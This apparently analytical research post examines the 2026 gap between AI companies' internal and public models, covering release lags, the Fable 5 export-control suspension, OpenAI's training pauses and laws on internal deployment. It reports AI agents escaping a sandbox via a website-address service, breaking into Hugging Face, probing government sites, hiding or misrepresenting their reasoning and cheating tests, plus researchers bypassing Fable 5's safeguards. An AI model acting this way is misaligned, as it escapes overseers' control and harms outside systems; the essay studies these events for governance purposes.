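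Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part in the study, so it may overrepresent people with strong views. The prediction of secrecy has also been too strong so far, since anyone can pay to use Claude Fable 5. However, its safeguards reportedly block some AI research, and Anthropic still had better unreleased models in early November.

### Safety work and testing

OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and other improvements before releasing GPT-4. Companies can shorten this work by assigning more people to it. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). AI can also do some of the testing, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

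More capable models need more checks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, the company would do about a sixth less of that work.

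The company also tightened the security of its research systems after finding that its Astra models might be dangerously good at hacking. In mid-August, many Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold because engineers had not yet moved them to safer systems. Work like this delays the company's own use of a model as well as the public's.

Some failures appear only when staff use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company discovered only during limited internal use, after its tests had missed them. Part of the delay before release therefore protects the public, even though the company has the model to itself in the meantime.

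Companies sometimes disagree about how much caution a model needs. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had slowed down over Astra, while Anthropic held that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. A company that takes longer over safety than its rivals risks losing customers and investors to them, so each has a reason to finish quickly.

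Regulation has sometimes delayed releases in one region. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, mostly because of data protection rules. Delays to the best models were rare. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model on Epoch's index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although developers there could build on the model immediately.

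The gap between AI companies and the public exists in the US too, so European rules explain little of it. The GovAI report suggests that American national security concerns may now be the greater obstacle for Europeans.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government then learned of their report.

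On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the US. The order explicitly covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

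Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all customers, including Americans, but kept selling its older models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the case the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The order depended on an unusual reading of the law. The Commerce Department had long held that a foreigner who uses software over the internet, without receiving the software or its code, has not imported anything. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that a bill before Congress would extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the department did not yet have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the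 order.

Anthropic also disputed the danger. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hindering legitimate defensive work.

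On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and made the same exception for Anthropic's foreign employees. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| Period | Anthropic's American staff | Anthropic's foreign staff | Selected organisations | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | No restriction | No restriction | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
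| 12 to 26 June | Not covered by the order | No access without a licence | Neither model | Neither model |
| 26 to 30 June | Not covered by the order | Mythos 5 allowed | Mythos 5 allowed | Neither model |
| From 1 July | No restriction | No restriction | Mythos 5, for some US organisations | Fable 5 |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was removing access "for all users", but did not make clear whether that included employees, so its American staff may have kept using the models. If they did, the order immediately created a gap, because they could still use a model that the public had just lost.

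Foreign staff, like the public, had no access for the first two weeks. This is unusual, because limits on release normally don't restrict internal use. But the government let foreign staff return to Mythos 5 five days before the public got Fable 5 back. The order also applied to only two models, so Anthropic could continue to train others.

The suspension added 19 days to the public's wait. Fable 5 returned 127 days after Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its general staff, and the public could use a Mythos-level Claude model on only three of those days.

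Some restrictions outlasted the order. At the start of July, only some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to other partners, including foreign ones. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the controls.

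Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before a broad release. This could lengthen the public's wait, but it would shorten the time in which only the company knows what a new model can do.

OpenAI faced similar pressure. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected a broader release within weeks.

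### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause came after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, described in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI was training an agent to find information in a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. The agent discovered that the service for looking up website addresses could still reach the internet, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The run did not stop automatically, and staff stopped it about two and a half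 hours after a human reviewer acknowledged an alert.

OpenAI decided never to resume training that model. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's research systems and found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

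OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October. The company counts 11 days from the day of the incident, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The wider pause may have been shorter, because Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided on it hours after disclosing other incidents on 25 September.

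This pause held back the company as well as the public. For a few days, OpenAI's staff could do less with their unreleased models, while customers presumably kept the released ones. Such a pause doesn't necessarily lengthen the release lag. If training and release are both delayed by two weeks, the company has the model to itself for the same length of time. Rivals did not have to pause, so OpenAI risked falling behind them.

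### The debate over keeping models internal

Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that future models should be released to the public. Mills (2026), in the 24 November Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies. The sources described discussions about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally, and whether to train new models at all.

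The sources were worried about controlling the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model may find better ways to cheat, including by getting around its safeguards. Researchers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but some of the newest internal models hide their reasoning or misrepresent it.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

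Neither company announced a decision to keep its future models internal, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only a week earlier. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how many employees favour the idea. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety, which here would mean releasing too much too soon.

Their solution could shift even more power to AI companies. If a company stopped releasing its best models but kept using them for research, the capability gap between its internal and public models would grow with every new model. Anthropic's reply also points to a weakness in the safety argument. A model that tricks its overseers could do a lot of damage inside the company, where it might help train its own successors.

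The sources also mention a compromise in which AI companies let outsiders use their best models only through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. A drug company could benefit from a model's work on proteins, but the AI company alone would decide what the model could be used for. Unless the product allowed it, the drug company could not use the model to look for flaws in its own software, check the AI company's claims or build a competing AI system.

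### What slowing down would do to the gap

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies in September to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei does not want them to stop training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains the plan:

1. Each company gives a permanent team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
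2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent this.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman supported the plan and promised that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed it too, but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

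These two ways of slowing down have opposite effects on the gap. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, again using the assumption that the internal time horizon is 2^(*L*/*D*) times the public one, where *L* is the release lag and *D* is the doubling time.

| Situation | Release lag | Doubling time | Internal horizon compared with public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new limits | 3 months | 4 months | 1.7 times |
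| Approval adds three months before release | 6 months | 4 months | 2.8 times |
| Progress in training slows by half | 3 months | 8 months | 1.3 times |
| Both | 6 months | 8 months | 1.7 times |

A rule that only delays release widens the gap, because the company keeps training and using better models in the meantime. Slower training narrows the gap if the release lag stays the same. In this example, the two effects cancel out when combined. But a company might respond to slower training by testing its models for longer, which would undo some of the narrowing.

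At least one bill before Congress would require approval before release, and Anthropic wants the government to have the legal power to block unsafe deployments. The effect of such a power would depend on whether deployment includes internal use. If it did, a company that failed to get approval would have to stop using the model too.

Limits on training are harder to enforce, because everyone can see a release but only insiders can see most training runs. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help, since they would look at the training process as well as finished models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front to set a good example also encourages other companies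 to race. If so, voluntary limits will be hard to keep, because each company will worry that the others are going faster.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of limits on how far AI may surpass people. A company could pass each limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, as Pachocki had just done for OpenAI's models. A company can calculate this before release, so the limits could also apply to internal models.

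Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. It could also lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which the measure does not count, so a company could stay within the limit while its internal models kept improving.

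Even an effective limit on training would leave the existing gap in place until the company released the models it already had. In the table's first situation, if training stopped completely and releases continued on schedule, the public would catch up in three months. If releases stopped too, staff would have better models than the public for as long as the pause lasted.

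## Whether the gap widens when progress speeds up

Slower training would narrow the gap between internal and public models, so faster progress should widen it. This is the fourth premise of the argument about power, and it depends on four claims:

1. AI progress is speeding up and will keep doing so.
2. The release lag isn't shrinking as fast.
3. A larger difference in measured capability lets a company do more that others can't.
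4. No other developer offers the public an equally good model sooner.

### What a three-month lag is worth

Insiders are ahead of the public by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*), where *L* is the release lag and *D* is the doubling time, both in months.

METR's time horizons supply values for *D*. Its original data from March 2025 had horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. For a three-month lag, the two estimates give:

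2^(3/7) ≈ 1.35

2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.78

If the public model succeeds at half of ten-hour tasks, the internal model succeeds at half of 13.5-hour tasks at the older pace of progress and half of 17.8-hour tasks at the newer pace. The table gives the same calculation for other delays.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days (the suspension of Fable 5) | 1.06 times | 1.13 times |
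| 3 months | 1.35 times | 1.78 times |
| 105 days (Mythos-level capability) | 1.41 times | 1.94 times |
| 6 months | 1.81 times | 3.17 times |

The effect also appears when progress isn't measured in time horizons. METR's study of Anthropic estimated that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. At that speed, a three-month lag equals 5.7 months of progress at the old pace.

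### Steady growth, one speed-up and continuing acceleration

Even if the gap is larger today, whether it keeps growing depends on the shape of growth. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers and a constant lag of three months.

| Growth in capability | Insiders' advantage after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 2 doublings every year | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
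| One speed-up: 2 doublings in the first year, then 4 every year | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Continuing acceleration: 2 doublings, then 4, then 8 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |

With steady growth, the ratio of insiders' horizon to the public's stays the same, but the difference in hours grows. Insiders have a horizon of 2.8 hours when the public has 2, and 28 hours when the public has 20. A single speed-up raises the ratio over the following three months, after which it stays at the new level. If the pace keeps rising, the ratio keeps rising too, even though companies wait no longer before release.

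After two years, the last two rows of the table are identical, so someone looking at the data then couldn't tell whether the gap was about to level off or double again. Forecasters were in much the same position in late 2026.

### Which pattern the data fit

According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so growth at the start of 2026 was already as fast as Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. That looks more like a single speed-up than continuing acceleration, although METR used harder tasks for the later estimate. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing power, but growth had not slowed by November.

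Epoch AI found a smaller change, with horizons growing 40% faster from October 2024. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. With a three-month lag, the leading model's horizon would then be 1.52 times as long as the trailing model's, up only from 1.35 times. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI links the speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models and warns that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up as much.

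Other measures sped up later. Anthropic's index began rising faster around October 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining results began improving faster in early 2026. Several speed-ups in a row would widen the gap just as continuing acceleration would. But these speed-ups come from different companies and measures, so it isn't safe to combine them.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the calculation, so the faster fall doesn't depend on it.

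OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of around 0.76, and Jakub Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A three-month lag would therefore equal a small part of that reduction at the old rate, but more than half of it at the new one.

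Whether the fall continues depends partly on its cause. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, considers a one-time catch-up the default explanation. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up that backlog.

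Part of the change could also be a measurement error. thezvi reports that Toby Ord is worried about this, and that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If it didn't correct for that, its figures probably understate the progress before 2026. But the new tokenizer came almost two years too early to explain a break in February 2026.

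Pachocki thinks a rapid series of pretraining advances, similar to what happened in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. That would mean progress keeps accelerating, but the loss figures so far fit a single break in the trend just as well.

### The AI Futures forecast

Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* uses a forecast to show what continuing acceleration could do. The forecast is of uplift in software research and development, and comes from the AI Futures model, built by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Insiders get the uplift from the newest model, while outsiders get that from a model three or six months older. The last two columns show the ratio between the two uplifts.

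| Forecast date | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders' uplift, 3-month lag | Outsiders' uplift, 6-month lag | Insiders' advantage, 3-month lag | Insiders' advantage, 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2? | 1.5? | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9.3 times | 25 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 times | 189 times |

The question marks are Nardo's. Each date marks a milestone in the forecast. In June 2028, companies would rather lose their human programmers than stop using AI to write code. By February 2029, AI matches the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work, and by May it is superintelligent.

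Almost all of the widening happens in the forecast's last nine months. The model's uplift is 3.3 in August 2028, 9 in November, 84 in February 2029 and 1,700 in May, so it grows 2.7-fold, then 9-fold, then 20-fold in successive three-month periods. With steady exponential growth, it would grow by the same factor in each period.

The calculation assumes that the lag stays fixed while research speeds up enormously. It also assumes that outsiders do the same work as insiders and can use the older model just as freely. Nardo expects the table to overestimate the gap, because outsiders will concentrate on subjects where AI helps less than in software.

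The dates are outdated because the AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Earlier dates alone wouldn't change the ratios, but the project has also started to account for the time it takes to retrain models with new methods. This makes very fast growth less likely and would reduce the largest ratios.

A ratio of uplifts can rise a little even with steady progress, because an uplift of 1 means no help. Suppose only the part above 1 grows, doubling every five months. When insiders have an uplift of 2, outsiders using a three-month-old model have 1.66, so insiders are 1.2 times ahead. When insiders reach 20, outsiders have 13.5, and the ratio is 1.5. The ratio can never go much higher than that if the doubling time stays the same, so a ratio of 20 requires growth that itself keeps speeding up.

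### If release lags shrink too

In the formula, the gap depends only on the ratio of lag to doubling time, so it stays the same if both halve. When the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6, a company that used to wait three months before release would have to release after about six and a half weeks to keep its advantage at 1.35.

The gap may have been about as large in 2026 as in 2023, even though progress had sped up. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after pretraining ended. Time horizons were then doubling about every seven months, so OpenAI's advantage was roughly one doubling, or 2 times. With the newer, shorter doubling time, the 105-day lag for Mythos-level capability gives an advantage of 1.9 times. But these are only two cases, and the GPT-4 lag is counted from an earlier stage of the model's development.

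AI can speed up some of the work before a release, such as writing safeguards and running tests, but official reviews may take as long as before. Nardo expects lags to grow for this reason, with governments playing a larger part in release decisions.

Even a short step of fixed length eventually widens the gap as progress speeds up. Suppose a three-month lag includes a government review that always takes one month, while the other two months shrink in proportion to the doubling time.

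| Doubling time | Release lag | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 months | 1.35 times |
| 3.5 months | 2 months | 1.49 times |
| 1.75 months | 1.5 months | 1.81 times |

The public waits half as long in the last row as in the first, yet is further behind.

### What a ratio of time horizons means in practice

A company whose model has twice the time horizon doesn't have twice the power, and its model may not even be measurably better. METR's January update narrowed the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5, but the upper bound was still 2.3 times the estimate. Of the 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. A 1.78-fold difference between two particular models could easily fall within that uncertainty.

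Some doublings are also easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer whose models were moving through the easier range would seem to speed up even if they weren't improving any faster. The best public models had passed that range by early 2025, so this effect can't explain the fast growth since then.

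Progress on real work gives a more modest estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures gives a 50% horizon of a little under one hour in March and a little over two hours in October. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every five months, so a three-month lag would mean about a 1.5-fold difference in horizon. The estimate is rough, and success depended heavily on the task. Agents managed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but 25% of the work of writing the code that runs finished models.

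A longer time horizon may help even less with work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a company's internal model is no better at choosing what to work on, the company's lead in programming will help less with strategy or research direction. METR also warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

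However, even when the ratio is modest, two models can differ decisively in one skill. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the simulated company network Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. During the weeks when OpenAI had Astra and the public had Sol, OpenAI could do something that Sol's users couldn't. Faster progress makes it more likely that a new model will cross a threshold like this before the public catches up.

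### Whether research gets harder

The gap will keep widening only if each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner. Suppose every doubling of capability makes research 30% faster. If each doubling takes 20% more work than the last, it will take 92% as long (1.2/1.3), and a company that releases its models after a fixed delay will have a growing lead in capability over the public. If each doubling takes 40% more work, it will take 108% as long (1.4/1.3), and the lead from the same delay will gradually shrink.

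Davidson (2026) breaks this loop into three steps in *Updates from METR report*. Better models do more of the research labour, the extra labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better models. After METR's study of Anthropic, Davidson thinks the link between better models and extra labour is much stronger than he used to believe.

The evidence on the next step is weaker. If progress has doubled in speed mainly because of AI labour, a shortage of chips for experiments can't be as strict a limit as some economists have claimed. But the shortage could still slow research later, when companies have far more AI researchers than experiments for them to run. Some new methods might also work only in larger models, which would force researchers to wait for more computing power. Davidson therefore sees runaway acceleration as more likely than before but far from inevitable.

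Improvements may also become harder to see. No model can predict text perfectly, so pretraining loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. OpenAI expects the loss to fall more slowly near that floor, but expects each small reduction to bring a larger gain in intelligence. A flattening loss curve would then look like diminishing returns even if the company's advantage were still growing.

### Rivals and open-weight models

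If a rival releases an equally good model after one month, a company's three-month lag effectively becomes one month, which means a gap of only 1.2 times at the newer doubling time.

In a rare direct comparison, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own text, with the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. So in November Microsoft was roughly level with a model that OpenAI had first released to partners in June. That is fast for a company catching up, but OpenAI had reached much lower losses by then.

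Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open-weight models have lagged the best released closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index, up from about three months in October 2025. The lag was about seven months on a visual test of furniture assembly. In cyber capabilities it was six to seven months in October 2026, longer than the roughly four months that the AI Security Institute had estimated for mid-2026. Open-weight models tend to do relatively better on published benchmarks than on private ones, so the four-month average may understate the lag.

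These lags start when a closed model is released, so they add to the company's own delay in releasing it. A three-month release delay and a four-month open-weight lag add up to seven months. Someone who can use only open-weight models would then be behind insiders by a factor of 2 with a doubling time of seven months, and by a factor of 3.8 with a doubling time of 3.6 months. As with other public models, the gap widens as progress speeds up, unless open-weight developers also catch up faster.

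They can still end a company's monopoly on a particular skill. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In April, the ability to write such exploits had been one of the main reasons for keeping Mythos Preview from the public.

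That protection would be weaker if leading companies stopped releasing their best models. Developers that train on other models' output would have less to learn from, and open-weight models could fall further behind.

### What would confirm or refute widening

The argument makes predictions that researchers could check during 2027.

| Measure | Evidence for a widening gap | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
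| Doubling time of time horizons | It falls well below 3.6 months and keeps falling | It stays near 3.6 months or rises |
| Release lag for each capability level | It stays at three months or grows | It shrinks at least as fast as the doubling time |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | It falls faster than 0.156 a year | It falls more slowly as OpenAI uses up its backlog |
| Success on real research work | Insiders' lead over users of public models grows | Both groups improve at the same pace |
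| Open-weight lag | It stays at four months or grows while progress speeds up | It shrinks at least as fast as the doubling time |

No single row is enough to show whether the gap is widening. With a doubling time of two months, a company with a three-month lag would be 2.8 times ahead, but a company that cut its lag to one month would be only 1.4 times ahead. A slower fall in pretraining loss would also be weak evidence against a widening gap if post-training were improving faster.

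The most direct test would be to give a company's best internal model and the best public model the same new tasks on the same day, and to repeat this every few months. The tasks should include some that are hard to check, and be numerous enough to detect a difference smaller than twofold. Outside evaluators already have some of what they need, since Anthropic shared benchmark scores for three unreleased models with METR. If evaluators also knew when staff first used each model, they could tell whether a change in the gap came from faster progress or a longer wait before release.

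## Rules and proposals for unreleased models

An AI company has to tell the public very little about a model before releasing it. Laws in California, New York and the European Union partly cover internal use, but lawmakers wrote them mainly to address accidents, attacks and loss of control. The fifth premise of the argument about power is that existing checks, including these laws, would not stop a company from abusing its advantage.

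### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Models trained with less compute fall outside it, however capable they are. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk.

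New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same wording on internal use as California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and approved amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to the California law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. As Delaney and colleagues explain, signatories must describe how they use a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

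The table includes New York's deadline for reporting incidents from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed in September 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025 |
| Regular reports on internal use | Risk summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Much the same as California | Description of how the company uses the model |
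| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |

The public won't see California's summaries of the risks from internal use of models. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law and allows only officials with a specific need to know to see them. The law explicitly lets state officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it doesn't explicitly let them share the summaries in the same way.

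California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

### Misuse by a company's own leaders

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

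- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An executive's use of a model to read a regulator's email would probably fall outside this definition, because the executive would be supervising the model and nobody would be hurt. Even an attack that cut a competitor's market value by billions might not count, because the law excludes losses in share value. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it offers little protection against officials who use a company's model to strengthen their own position.

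The EU's code comes somewhat closer, because it requires companies to assess a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of risk and to protect against insiders. But an insider threat usually means someone acting against the company. Delaney and colleagues identify no provision about leaders who use a model to gain power for the company.

Ordinary criminal law prohibits hacking and blackmail, with or without AI, but prosecutors have to find out about these crimes before they can act. Other ways of gaining power, such as lobbying with a much better model or using it to advance faster in research, may be legal.

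The fifth premise is therefore partly true. Current AI laws don't directly address a company's use of a model to gain power, though other laws forbid the most obvious abuses. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes a related criticism. It credits SB 53 with holding companies to their own commitments but argues that transparency is not enough.

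### Three gaps in the rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines AI laws in California, New York and the EU, as well as a 2025 federal bill, and finds three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight.

First, the scope of the rules is unclear. Both state laws require companies to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to develop commercial models shouldn't qualify for that exemption, but nobody has tested its limits.

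Another gap arises when a company keeps changing a model after assessing it. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further every day in February and connect it to new tools. By March the model could be much more capable, even if the company considered each change too small to report. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a company's best model could have a horizon almost 1.8 times as long by the next quarterly summary.

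Kwon and Casper call the third gap information asymmetry. Regulators can't independently find out which internal models exist, what they can do or how staff use them. An internal model may produce none of the user complaints, outside research and press coverage that a released product does. This can leave officials needing information to show that a law applies, but unable to demand it until they have shown that it does.

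New York will require large developers to register, so officials will know which companies to watch but not which models those companies have. Both states will receive summaries rather than the underlying test results and will have no independent way to check them. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator has inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit clinical trial plans before the trials begin.

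One remedy is to base legal duties on what a model does. A model that does important work, reaches sensitive systems or runs with fewer safeguards would be covered even if its developer called it research. Regulators would struggle to verify these conditions from outside the company, so Kwon and Casper also consider a limit based on the total computing power used to run the model. That would be easier to check but might miss a dangerous model that ran only briefly.

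They also list possible penalties, including fines that grow with revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models. Another option is to block a company's releases until its internal use complies with the rules, though this could widen the capability gap if it were the only penalty.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, shows how much can depend on a company's judgement. The version in force in March 2026 required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its risk analysis in either of two situations:

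- when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model
- within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview widely available to its staff on 24 February and published its risk discussion of the model 42 days later, on 7 April. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was probably too late under the rule on public deployment, because some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The author was unsure whether Anthropic had also broken the 30-day rule.

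The answers to both questions depend on words that the policy didn't define. One commenter thought "public deployment" naturally meant that ordinary people could use the model, and they couldn't use this one. Others replied that Anthropic had quoted the public-deployment rule in its system card when explaining why it was publishing the discussion. For the 30-day rule, Anthropic had judged the risk from misaligned models "very low, but higher than for previous models", which doesn't settle whether the increase was significant.

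The 30 days also began only when Anthropic decided that the model qualified, and the policy set no deadline for that decision. If the company decided after 8 March, it published in time, even though staff had been using the model for almost two weeks by then.

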